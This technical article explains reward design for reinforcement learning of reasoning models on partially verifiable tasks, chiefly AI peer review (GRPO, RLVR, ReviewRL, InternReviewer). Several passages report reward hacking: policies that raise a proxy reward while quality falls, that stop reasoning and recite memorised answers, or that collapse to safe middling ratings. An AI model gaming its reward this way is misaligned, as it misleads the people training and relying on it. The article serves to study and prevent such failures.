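# Reward design for partially verifiable tasks in reinforcement learning of reasoning models

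## From checkable answers to open-ended judgements

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, a scoring rule gives that output a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. Developers of large language models use this method to build reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Much of that training uses mathematics and programming problems, because a short program can check whether an answer is right.

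Many useful tasks resemble these only in part. In peer review, a referee reads a scientific manuscript, writes an assessment and gives a rating. A program can compare a model's rating with the ratings that human referees gave the same manuscript, but it can't settle whether the assessment is good. Peer review is therefore a *partially verifiable task*, meaning that some component or criterion of the output, or some later consequence of it, can be checked, and the rest needs judgement. Whoever designs the reward for such a task has to decide what to check, how to score the rest, and how to combine the results into the single number that the training algorithm takes.

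### The training loop

A round of training starts with a prompt, such as a competition problem. The model being trained, called the *policy* when treated as a rule for producing outputs from prompts, writes several complete answers. Each answer, including its reasoning, is a *rollout*, and the rollouts differ because the policy picks its words partly at random. The scoring rule gives each rollout a reward. An optimiser then adjusts the model's parameters to make the words of the better rollouts more probable and those of the worse ones less probable, and the next round begins with the updated policy. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 rounds, with 32 questions per round and 16 rollouts per question, or about 5.3 million rollouts in total (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

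Reinforcement learning can reward every action, which for a language model means every token (a word or piece of a word), but the reward usually comes only at the end. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) explain in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that an outcome reward is zero for every token except the last, which receives the score of the whole response. A three-hundred-line solution with one bad line therefore gets a single score, which doesn't show where the error is.

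A raw reward is also a poor guide to how hard the optimiser should push. A correct answer to a problem that the policy always solves carries almost no news, and a correct answer to one it hardly ever solves carries a lot. So the algorithm needs a baseline, some estimate of how well the policy would ordinarily do on this prompt. The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to supply the estimate, typically about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the other rollouts for the same prompt serve as the baseline. With $G$ rollouts and rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the *advantage* of rollout $i$ is

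$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma_r$ is their standard deviation. Every token in the rollout receives this same advantage. If it is positive, the update raises the probability of those tokens, and if it is negative, the update lowers it. The algorithm also clips the update, so that one step cannot move the probabilities far, and charges a penalty as the policy drifts from a frozen earlier copy of itself.

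Four rollouts are enough to see how this behaves:

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0/0, set to 0 |
| 0.81, 0.80, 0.80, 0.81 | 0.805 | 0.005 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |

With two right answers out of four, the optimiser pushes the right ones up and the wrong ones down by equal amounts. A single right answer gets a stronger push. When all four are right, every rollout's reward equals the mean and the formula gives zero over zero. Implementations such as the one in *SCOPE-RL* (2026) then set the advantage to zero, while *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a small constant to the denominator, which has the same effect. Either way, the policy learns nothing from the reward on that prompt. The same happens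 when all four are wrong, which is a bigger problem because the policy has yet to learn how to solve those prompts.

*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls these zero-variance prompts, and trainers work to avoid them. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists remedies including DAPO, which detects zero-variance groups and samples again, and GRESO, which predicts from earlier rounds which prompts will be uninformative and skips them. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, filtered their questions before training. They ran a weak model and a strong model 16 times each on every question, then removed questions that the weak model solved at least 15 times and questions that the strong model never solved, many of which they suspected were ambiguous or mislabelled. This and some related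 filters cut their collection from 209,600 questions to 91,900.

The last row of the table matters for every reward that is not a program check. GRPO responds to differences within a group and ignores their absolute size, so a gap of 0.01 between rollouts produces the same advantages as a gap of 1. If a model assigns the scores with random variation of 0.01, and the rollouts differ in nothing else, training reinforces that noise as strongly as it would a real difference in quality. A second problem is that GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If the reward for a review depends only on its rating, training makes each sentence of the assessment more or less probable according to how good the rating was, whether or not the sentence was sound.

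### Where verifiable rewards came from

The idea of rewarding correct answers is older than its current name. *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, took its reward during GRPO training from a *reward model*, a network that scores responses, rather than from a program that checks answers. DeepSeek trained this network on examples labelled by a rule based on whether the answer was correct. Training against it raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The paper warned that algorithms of this family rely completely on the reward signal, although even a carefully annotated dataset of mathematical reasoning steps contained about 20% wrong labels.

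In November 2024, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", or RLVR, in *Tülu 3*. Until then, the usual source of reward was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people choose between pairs of responses and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Lambert and colleagues kept the training objective but replaced the reward model with a function that returns 10 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. About half of their 29,946 prompts came from GSM8K and MATH, and the rest were instructions with a constraint that a program can test. They trained with PPO rather than GRPO. Although RLVR and GRPO are often mentioned together, RLVR refers to the source of the reward, while GRPO is a method for using the reward to update the model.

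One of their experiments bears directly on the choice between programs and reward models. They found that the correctness reward alone did better on GSM8K than the correctness reward plus a reward model's scores, which mostly added noise. The gains from RLVR were modest, though. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, and the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%. They also saw over-optimization, with policies that moved further from their starting point usually having lower average scores across the full set of benchmarks.

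*DeepSeek-R1* combined GRPO with rule-based rewards at scale. The reward for DeepSeek-R1-Zero was the equally weighted sum of an accuracy reward (for a boxed answer that matches the reference or code that passes its tests) and a format reward for enclosing the reasoning in the right tags. DeepSeek trained this model without supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model first learns to imitate example outputs. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

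DeepSeek deliberately kept learned reward models out of the reasoning tasks. Retraining them takes computation and complicates the pipeline, but the main reason was *reward hacking*, in which the reward used in training (the *proxy reward*) rises while the quality it stands for fails to keep up or even falls. DeepSeek had seen this happen when it trained against its own reward model for helpfulness, as the reward climbed while performance on Codeforces programming problems declined. It did use learned reward models for the final DeepSeek-R1 model, which also had to handle ordinary conversation, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the closing stage.

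According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, a program check costs next to nothing, returns the same score every time, and resists flattery "when the proxy equals the goal". That last condition is the most important, and it can fail even when a program computes the whole reward. Wang and colleagues trained a model with such a reward, which combined a reward for correct answers with one that depended on length, meant to discourage rambling. Output length collapsed while the reward kept rising, and inspection showed that the model had largely stopped reasoning and was reciting memorised answers.

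The statistical problem in learning from human preferences is to estimate what people want from noisy comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that when a program checks correctness instead, most of the noise disappears and the difficulty becomes finding rare successes in a huge space of possible responses. The check covers only a narrow notion of quality, and subjective tasks still need human feedback, so the work treats RLVR as a complement to it.

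### What a check requires

A program can turn an output into a trustworthy reward if there is a known target, a way to compare the output with it, and agreement that matching the target counts as success. The last condition is the easiest to forget, because a check can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing. *UI-Mate* (2026), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, requires every check to return 0 on the task's starting state and 1 on a reference state in which the task is complete. A separate stage then tests whether the check captures the instruction or merely agrees with the reference. For example, a check for moving a file to another folder might look only in the destination. It would correctly return 0 on the starting state and 1 on the reference state, but it would also return 1 if the agent copied the file and left the original behind.

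An integer answer meets all the requirements about as well as anything can. If the answer key holds the number 12, for example, the policy puts its final answer in a box, and a program extracts the contents and compares them with the key. The comparison takes some care even in mathematics, and Cheng and colleagues use a symbolic program to avoid counting differences in notation as errors. It is fair to ask whether a right answer is enough for success when the reasoning behind it may be wrong, but few people would dispute that it is for a contest problem.

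A free-form science answer can also be checked against a *reference*, an answer someone wrote for the same question. The comparison is difficult because a correct response may share hardly any words with the reference. Cheng and colleagues use a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which gives 1 if the response entails the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. The word *verifier* covers both this model and a program. Cheng and colleagues considered the science questions and their verifier noisier, so they kept only the science questions on which the strong model's success rate beat the weak model's by at least half. This filter left 3,600 of 31,700 questions. Short answers are easier to compare, and *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) points out that researchers had tested several methods of this sort only on answers of about ten words.

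Many exam questions fall in this region. *StructVRM* (2025), from ByteDance, sorts questions into three groups by how well they can be verified. *Verifiable* questions allow an exact match. *Hard-to-verify* questions have several parts, any of which may be right or wrong. *Non-verifiable* questions require a grader to infer whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. In the exam data that ByteDance analysed, 62.88% of questions were verifiable and 37.12% fell into the other two groups. In one four-part electrochemistry problem, two parts require a number and two require an explanation, so a rule can mark only the numbers. ByteDance trained a verifier to mark each part 0 or 1 against the reference. The reward is the average, so three correct parts out of four earn 0.75, where an all-or-nothing rule would give 0.

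That verifier agreed with human experts on 96.83% of a held-out set, a high rate that still leaves about one disagreement in thirty. Testing on a fixed set of answers also can't show how the verifier performs once a policy trains against it. The label "non-verifiable" can mislead too, because even those questions come with reference answers. The ByteDance scheme therefore ranks tasks by how hard it is to compare a response with its reference, and assumes that a suitable reference exists, which is doubtful for a peer review or a poem.

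A model's rating in a peer review can be scored by its difference from a target, such as the average human rating. But there is much less agreement about what counts as success here than in tasks with checkable answers. Referees disagree with one another, and their average reflects the opinions of a few people, which may differ from what the paper deserved. The written assessment has no answer key. Two excellent reviews of the same manuscript can raise different objections, so differing from the human review doesn't prove that a model's review is wrong. *ReviewRL* (2025) accordingly describes reviewing as a non-verifiable problem with a partially verifiable outcome, the rating.

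Poems are harder to verify, but a request for one can still include a requirement that a program can check. DeepSeek's fine-tuning data include a request for a short poem ending in "was tentacles all along". A program can test the last words exactly, but it would also give full marks to a response consisting only of those words. Matching the ending doesn't make the poem good, and there is no target to compare the quality of the verse against. DeepSeek names writing as a task for which dependable rewards are difficult to construct. Where it had no reliable signal, it used human annotation to create training examples and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps.

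### Three forms of partial verifiability

The review and the poem fall short of full verifiability in different ways, and the difference affects what a designer can do about it.

Sometimes only one component of the output is checkable, such as the rating in a review or the numerical parts of the electrochemistry problem. In the review, a policy can get the full reward from the rating while the written assessment becomes vague or wrong, unless another part of the reward depends on the text.

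In other tasks some *criteria* are checkable. The check covers the whole output but only tests narrow properties, such as whether the sections are present, the works cited exist or the poem ends as requested. *ProReviewer* (2026), an agent for scientific reviewing, has a completeness reward of this type. It awards a quarter of the total for including each of the following: a summary, at least one strength, at least one weakness and an overall score. A review that lists only "clearly written" as a strength and "more experiments needed" as a weakness would meet the strength and weakness requirements, and *ProReviewer* scores the quality of the content separately. The constrained instructions in *Tülu 3* are another example of checkable criteria.

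Under GRPO, partial credit of this kind can help when no rollout meets every requirement in a prompt. A strict pass-or-fail reward would give the whole group zero, and the policy would learn nothing from that prompt. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a model marks each requirement separately, and a response that meets two of three earns 2/3, so rewards within the group can still differ. The drawback is that incomplete responses also earn some reward.

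The remaining form uses a *later event*, which can help assess a judgement that nobody could check when the reviewer made it. If a reviewer doubted a result and other laboratories failed to reproduce it two years later, the doubt becomes more credible. The event provides a training target that the output itself lacked, and developers need not wait for new events, since they can train on old papers whose outcomes they already know. But such events follow only some papers, and their causes vary. A sound study may go unnoticed, and a retraction may have nothing to do with the flaw the reviewer suspected.

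Any checkable signal can serve as an *anchor*, tying the reward to something other than a model's opinion. The parts of the task that the anchor does not cover are usually left to a *judge*, a language model that scores or compares free-form outputs. Judges follow written instructions. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), which treats creative writing as non-verifiable, these instructions reserve 9 or 10 points for responses that follow every instruction and give 6 to 8 to those that leave something out, such as a response with one example when three were requested. A *rubric* breaks the judgement into weighted criteria, each marked as met or not met, and the reward is calculated from the results. A program may be able to check some of the criteria, but the others depend on a model's opinion, which brings back the risk of reward hacking that led DeepSeek not to use reward models for its mathematics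 problems.

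## A human rating as the checkable part of a review

The rating is the only part of a review with an obvious number to check it against. Researchers at Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and elsewhere built a reward around it in *ReviewRL*, released in August 2025. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys several other reviewing systems that use reinforcement learning. They include REMOR, whose reward measures textual qualities such as criticism and relevance, and CycleResearcher, in which one model's predicted review scores serve as the reward for another model that writes papers. ReviewRL trains the rating and the text together, which makes it useful for studying how the two interact.

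### How ReviewRL works

Before the policy reviews a paper, a small language model writes three questions about the paper's novelty, its methods and its relation to earlier work. An agent searches the preprint server arXiv for answers, and the policy receives the results along with the paper. The *ReviewRL* team had model judges compare these answers with answers written without a search, and the judges preferred the searched ones for factual accuracy in 95% of cases. That figure is probably too high, because the team told the judges which answer came from the search, and to prefer it if both were equally correct but it gave extra checkable details. There is better evidence that the search helps in the finished system's score for correct claims, which dropped from 4.52 to 4.35 out of 5 when the team removed the retrieved material.

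The team then used supervised fine-tuning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on reviews with long written-out reasoning, all for papers submitted to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Most work on the subject relies on this large machine-learning conference because it publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers.

For the reinforcement learning itself, the team gathered 17,877 papers, mostly from ICLR and from NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. They converted every venue's ratings to a scale from 1 to 10 and took each paper's average as the target. If $s$ is that average and $\hat{s}$ is the policy's rating, the rating reward is

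$$R_{\text{rating}} = \exp\left(-\frac{(s-\hat{s})^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This is a bell curve that peaks at the human average, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the credit falls with distance from that average. A format penalty subtracts from the credit for each required element missing from the output, such as the reasoning block. The team then limited the result, $R_{\text{rule}}$, to between 0 and 1.

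A second language model supplies the other half of the reward. It compares the new review with a reference, which is either a summary of the paper's human reviews or a meta-review from an existing dataset, and has to say which is better. Ties are not allowed. $R_{\text{judge}}$ is 1 if the new review wins and 0 if it loses, and the total is

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{rule}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{judge}}$$

Setting $\sigma$ to 1 for illustration, and assuming full credit for an exact rating and no format errors, the rewards come out as follows:

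| Gap between ratings | Rating reward | Total if the review loses | Total if the review wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.51 |

A review with a perfect rating earns 0.50 if the judge prefers the reference, which is less than the 0.57 earned by a review that wins with a rating two points off. Changing $\sigma$ cannot reverse this order, because a winning review always earns at least 0.50 and a losing one at most 0.50. The rating therefore only affects the order of reviews that received the same verdict. It can still determine which rollouts are reinforced when all the rollouts for a paper win or all lose, because their rewards then differ only through rating and format.

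Because the rating reward is bell-shaped, moving from two points off to one raises it by 0.47, but moving from four points off to three raises it by only about 0.01. A policy that starts far from the human ratings therefore gets almost no indication of whether to raise or lower its own.

### What the training changed

The team tested the model on 472 papers from ICLR 2025. The mean squared error, which is the average of the squared gaps between predicted and human ratings, fell from 2.83 after fine-tuning to 2.59 after reinforcement learning. This is a small change, from a typical error of about 1.68 rating points to 1.61. The model's ranking of the papers improved far more. Its Spearman correlation with the human ranking, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, rose from 0.34 to 0.63. The error varied little with the choice of algorithm. It was 2.59 with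 Reinforce++, the team's default, 2.63 with GRPO and 2.69 with PPO.

The 0.63 correlation would probably be lower on an ordinary batch of submissions, because the team picked test papers whose average ratings were spread about evenly over the scale, while most papers at a real conference sit near the middle. It is easier to tell a 2 from a 9 than a 5 from a 6, so an even spread raises the correlation for any model with some ability to judge papers. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking*, tested two of the same earlier systems on another set of ICLR 2025 papers. DeepReview-7B reached 0.30 there, compared with 0.54 in the *ReviewRL* test, and CycleReviewer-8B reached 0.28, compared with 0.48, though the two teams may have run these models differently.

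A third language model scored seven qualities of the review text from 1 to 5. Analytical depth rose from 3.99 after fine-tuning to 4.18 after reinforcement learning, and the other six scores rose as well. When the team trained a version with only the rating and format rewards, the text was no better than after fine-tuning. Six scores were lower and one was higher, none by more than 0.07. This makes sense because the rating reward credits every sentence of a review equally, so it doesn't specifically favor better text.

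The judge's preference therefore accounts for the better text scores. It is less clear how much the reviews themselves improved. One language model rewarded the text in training and another scored it in the test, using overlapping lists of qualities, so some of the gain may reflect preferences that the two models share.

### Why ratings collapse

When the team tried reinforcement learning without fine-tuning first, the policy ended up rating most papers around 6. Their explanation is that language models tend to overrate papers, so the early rollouts carry little information and the reward signal is weak. Results from *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark of how language models behave as reviewers, are consistent with this tendency to overrate. In one comparison, all five models gave far too few ratings from 3 to 6, where most human ratings lie. One of them gave an 8 in 58.6% of cases, while human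 reviewers did so in about 10%. OpenReviewer, which was fine-tuned on real reviews, came closest to the human distribution.

The reward alone can also push a policy toward middle ratings when the policy can't tell papers apart. Suppose half the papers have a human average of 4 and half have 6. With $\sigma$ at 1, a policy that always answers 5 earns 0.61, while one that guesses between 4 and 6 at random earns 0.57. Choosing 4 or 6 earns more than answering 5 only if the policy is right at least 55% of the time. If the averages are instead 3 and 8, always answering 5.5 earns 0.04 and random guessing earns 0.50, so the reward no longer favours the middle.

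The second remedy in *ReviewRL* is to resample the training papers. A large share had average ratings between 5 and 6, so the team used fewer of these and repeated papers with very high or very low ratings. Resampling alone reduced the collapse in ratings but did not eliminate it, while resampling combined with fine-tuning produced ratings across the whole scale. However, the policy then trains on a much larger share of very strong and very weak papers than a real conference receives, and it may learn to give extreme ratings too often.

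### How far human reviewers agree

So far the human average has counted as the right answer. NeurIPS has twice tested how repeatable its judgements are by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. In 2014 the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, and each accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran that experiment as the conference's chairs, report a correlation of 0.55 between the committees' average scores in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2021 repeat with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, compared with the 35% expected from random decisions at the same acceptance rate. The correlation between their average first scores was 0.575. On 24 papers, each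 committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions.

Those correlations are between averages of several reviews, and single reviews agree much less. In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) analysed the ratings that ICLR 2025 reviewers gave before the submissions' authors replied. They estimated the variance between papers at 0.49 and the variance among reviews of the same paper at 2.05. Differences between papers therefore account for $0.49/(0.49+2.05)$, or 19%, of the variation in ratings, which is also the correlation between two reviews of one paper.

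Averaging improves matters by a known amount if reviewers err independently. When two single reviews correlate at $r$, the averages of two separate panels of $k$ reviewers correlate at

$$R_k = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

With $r = 0.19$, the formula predicts a correlation of 0.32 for panels of two and 0.49 for panels of four. Arbuzov and colleagues took papers with four reviews, compared the average of two with the average of the other two, and found a correlation of 0.31, close to the prediction for panels of two.

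Even an average of four ratings is a noisy target. A model that perfectly predicted the quality that reviewers jointly perceive would still correlate with the human averages at only about 0.70, the square root of 0.49.

The effect on the reward is larger than one would expect from that number. In a pool of papers with these variances, bell-shaped distributions and $\sigma$ again set to 1, a policy that always gave a paper's shared quality exactly would earn an average rating reward of about 0.81. A policy that ignored the paper and always gave the pool's average would earn about 0.71, so telling papers apart can add only about 0.1. If the pool is resampled so that the human averages are spread evenly from 1 to 10, always answering 5.5 earns only 0.28.

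*Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)*, by Jiang and Ng of the website paperreview.ai, reports higher agreement. For ICLR 2025 papers, they found a Spearman correlation of 0.41 between two human reviewers and 0.42 between their AI reviewer and one human, and they suggest that the system is approaching human-level performance. The test had only 147 papers and used the public reviews, which show the scores after discussion, when agreement is higher. It also compared the AI with a single reviewer. By the arithmetic above, the AI score and one human's score would each correlate at about 0.65 with the reviewers' shared view, while the average of four humans would correlate at 0.86.

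Random error in the target harms training less than it harms evaluation. All the rollouts for a paper are scored against the same target, so a panel that happened to be harsh pushes the policy towards too low a rating. But the next paper may have had a generous panel, and over thousands of papers these errors largely cancel because they can't be predicted from the manuscripts.

Rating errors that can be predicted from the manuscript are more dangerous because a policy can learn them. If reviewers are stricter in one research area than in another, a policy earns more reward by giving papers in that area lower ratings. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) discusses this kind of difference and also notes that an average score leaves out information. A reward based on ratings treats a sound paper that adds little the same as a potentially transformative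 idea with poor execution if their reviewers gave both a 6.

Reviewers can also agree and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence note that two committees could agree perfectly by choosing the papers with the most references. When they looked up the 2014 papers seven years later, they found no significant correlation between scores and citations among the accepted papers, but they did find one among the rejected papers they could trace. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying weak papers and poor at identifying strong ones. A policy trained on such ratings therefore gets a more reliable training signal at the low end of the scale than at the high end.

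More recent ratings are even less reliable. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that the correlation between two reviewers' underlying judgements of the same paper, before rounding to the rating scale, fell from 0.27 at ICLR 2023 to 0.19 at ICLR 2027. Up to 2025, at least, clear "accept" ratings became rarer and papers bunched around the acceptance line, so the same amount of disagreement between reviewers was larger relative to the differences between papers. ICLR 2027 also used a four-level scale instead of a six-level one and had collected only about three reviews per paper by early November 2026. Arbuzov and colleagues expect the ratings of two three-reviewer panels at that conference to correlate at 0.36.

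### Scores from before or after the rebuttal

Reviewers may also revise their ratings after reading the authors' rebuttal. Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, collected 184,857 pairs of reviews and rebuttals to train a reviewing agent but left out the ratings, because the available ones are usually final scores. Suppose a reviewer writes that a paper lacks an essential comparison and gives it a 3, then raises the score to 6 after the authors add the comparison. A dataset that pairs the first review with the final score would train the model on a serious, unanswered objection alongside a favourable rating. Su and colleagues called this label noise and rewarded the agent for other things, such as resemblance to expert reviews and citations that a program can check.

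The problem is common enough to matter. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, recorded ICLR scores before and after the rebuttal. In 2025, reviewers raised 23% of the ratings and lowered 1%, and the average rose from 4.78 to 5.15. Although three quarters of the ratings stayed the same, a single changed rating can alter a reward based on a paper's average, and that average changed for 54% of papers. Among papers whose average rose, the mean increase was 0.76 points, from 5.21 to 5.97. For a paper with that increase, a policy that predicted the first-round average exactly would be 0.76 points off the final one. With $\sigma$ at 1, it would earn 0.75 when it should have earned 1.

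Among ICLR 2025 papers that were not withdrawn, the correlation between two reviews rose from 0.15 for initial scores to 0.33 for final scores. This makes the final scores look more reliable, but Arbuzov and colleagues doubt that it reflects better judgement, because almost all the changes were increases. Reviewers raised half of the ratings that were more than 2.5 points below a paper's other ratings, but lowered only one in twenty of those at least 2.5 points above.

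They then simulated score changes with this pattern, without giving the simulated reviewers any new information about the papers. Agreement still rose, from 0.15 to 0.26, but the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Real rebuttals contain information, and some correct a reviewer's mistake, so the true effect on selection may be better than this. Still, the simulation shows that higher agreement does not prove higher accuracy.

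The NeurIPS experiments provide similar evidence. In 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average scores barely changed after discussion, rising from 0.575 to 0.586. For the 2014 data, Cortes and Lawrence fitted a model that splits a rating into the paper's common quality, the reviewer's general strictness and the reviewer's personal opinion of the paper, with variances of 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. With strictness removed, the average ratings of two independent panels of three should have correlated at 0.75, but the actual correlation was 0.55. One possible reason is that reviewers on the same committee had influenced one another, which would make their common view look more widely shared than it was.

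Using first-round scores meets the objection without discarding the ratings. *ProReviewer* matches each paper's initial submission with its first reviews and initial scores, so the manuscript, text and number all come from the same stage of review. This works only if someone saved the early scores, because the review site overwrites them. The public scores for ICLR 2026 are also usable, because the organisers restored them to their pre-discussion state after a security incident. First-round scores are noisier, but they seem the better choice for training a model to write a first review, because the model is given the same manuscript the reviewers read and has no rebuttal to take into account.

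### Other ways to reward a rating

*ProReviewer* also uses a simpler rating reward, which falls in a straight line with the gap:

$$r = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{|\hat{s}-\bar{s}|}{\kappa}\right)$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is the human average and $\kappa$ is the width of the scale, which is 9 for ratings from 1 to 10. Each point of error lowers the reward by 0.11 however large the error is, so a policy that is far off still gets more reward for moving closer. The drawback is that nearly any policy scores well. With the first-round variances for ICLR 2025, the conference that supplied ProReviewer's training papers, a policy that always answered with the pool's average would score about 0.91, and one that rated each paper exactly at its shared quality would score about 0.94.

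On 1,000 ICLR 2026 papers, the trained model scored 0.88 on this measure, the team's reimplementation of ReviewRL scored 0.89, and a large model without special training scored 0.83. These scores are only loosely comparable with 0.91 because ICLR used a different scale that year. Even so, a score of this kind can't show that a model distinguishes good papers from bad ones.

If the rating were the only reward, GRPO would scale even tiny differences in it up to the same size as large ones. When the rating is added to other rewards, the effect of those differences depends on how large they are relative to differences in the other rewards. In the first phase of training, when fixed rules computed every reward, the team gave the rating twice the weight of the other rewards. Once the judge's quality score was added, the rating had half the weight of that score.

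If the only problem with a policy's ratings is that they are too high, they may not need a reward, because a correction can shift or stretch the scale afterwards. Jiang and Ng, for example, have their model give seven separate scores, for qualities such as originality and soundness, and combine them into an overall rating by linear regression fitted to 150 papers with human scores. Such a correction can't fix a collapsed policy, because ratings that are all close to 6 have almost no variation to stretch.

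A model can also be trained on ratings without having to predict them. Zheng and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter model two papers and rewarded it for picking the one with the higher average ICLR rating. A comparison within one conference doesn't depend on what a 6 means there, and the model can't play safe by predicting a middling rating. However, the comparison is less reliable when the averages are close. With the ICLR 2025 variances and four reviews per paper, the paper with the higher average is the better one in the reviewers' shared view about 64% of the time when the averages differ by half a point, 76% when they differ by one point, and 92% when they differ by two. The team therefore discarded training pairs whose scores were too close. They took many of the remaining pairs from similar research areas, which should also limit the effect of one area being stricter than another.

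To rank all the papers at a conference, the trained model first compares many pairs. The Bradley–Terry model then converts the results into a ranking. It assigns each paper $i$ a strength $\theta_i$, assumes that paper $i$ beats paper $j$ with probability $e^{\theta_i}/(e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j})$, and finds the strengths that best fit the comparisons. *From Replication to Redesign* (2025), which used this method with a group of language model agents, recovered a high-quality ranking from less than 2% of the possible pairs.

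Zheng and colleagues report that their model improves on DeepReview-14B, a model twice its size that rates papers one at a time, by an average of 21.8%. More than half of that improvement comes from a single measure of how well each model finds the top 20 papers. The two models ranked the full set of papers about equally well, with Spearman correlations of 0.41 and 0.40. Zheng and colleagues' model also outputs a choice between two papers, which is of little use to authors who want to know what is wrong with their own.

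All of these rewards reduce the reviewers' opinions to an average or a ranking. A paper rated 5, 5, 6 and 6 has the same average as one rated 3, 3, 8 and 8, but reviewers disagree much more about the second. To reward a model for predicting this disagreement, a designer can have it predict the whole distribution of ratings and score the prediction with a *proper scoring rule*, a formula that gives the best average score when the predicted probabilities match the true ones.

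*Judging with Confidence* (2025) applies this to judges that predict which of two responses people will prefer. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A. The judge states a probability $p$ that a person will choose A, $y$ records one person's choice (1 for A, 0 for B), and the penalty is the Brier score, $(p-y)^2$. The average penalty is $0.6(1-p)^2 + 0.4p^2$, which is smallest at $p = 0.6$, so the judge gains nothing by overstating its confidence. A logarithmic version has the same property but penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. The same problem arises for questions with correct answers. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that the usual reward for correct answers encourages models to guess when unsure, and describes a method that has the model state its confidence along with its answer and rewards both.

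For a review, the policy would assign a probability to each level of the rating scale. The reward would score this prediction against each of the four referees' ratings separately, so the policy would also have to predict disagreement among them. The reward would still encourage safe predictions, however. Only 19% of the variation in first-round ratings at ICLR 2025 was between papers, so a policy that predicted the conference's usual spread of ratings for every paper would score nearly as well as one that had read each paper closely.

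## Checking structure, citations and evidence by program

A program can check parts of a review's text as well as its rating, provided the policy puts them where the program can find them. Designers therefore instruct the policy to place the review between two tags, which separate it from the reasoning, and to use set headings, number its citations and end with a list of the cited papers. A program can then split the output at these marks and run narrow tests, such as whether a heading is present, whether a citation number has an entry in the list, or whether the policy retrieved the paper in that entry.

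Su and colleagues, who left ratings out of their data, built most of their reward from tests like these. They trained one agent, InternReviewer, to write a first review of a paper and another, InternAdvocate, to write the authors' reply. Both started from a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters and went straight to reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning. Existing review datasets contain no good examples of a reviewer using a search tool, and the team expected a model that imitated those reviews to stop searching.

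The agents' search tool covers 593,092 computer science papers from arXiv. For InternReviewer, it excludes papers posted later than 120 days before the conference's submission deadline, so the agent works from literature the human reviewers could also have read. A log records everything the tool returns.

### How InternReviewer's reward works

The total reward is a plain sum. One term comes from a model called POLAR, which scores how closely the review resembles a human review of the same paper and contributes between −2 and 2. Programs compute all the others:

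| Component | Test | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sections | Share of the five headings present (summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions, references) | 0 to 1 |
| Length | Between 2,000 and 10,000 characters | +0.5, otherwise −0.5 |
| Search | One or two rounds of searching | +1; −1 for none, −0.6 for any other number |
| Citation match | Citation numbers in the text are exactly those in the reference list | +1, otherwise −1; minus 0.6 for duplicate entries and 0.3 for numbers out of order |
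| Search log | Every paper in the reference list appears in the log | +1, otherwise −1 |

Su and colleagues state only the penalty for the last test, but their reported totals add up only if a clean list earns +1.

The limits on searching discourage an agent from skipping the search and writing from memory, or from continuing to search to put off writing the review. The search-log test requires the title and arXiv identifier of each reference to match a paper that the tool returned during that rollout, and a single failure brings the full penalty. Su and colleagues justify this by arguing that one invented reference destroys the credibility of a whole review.

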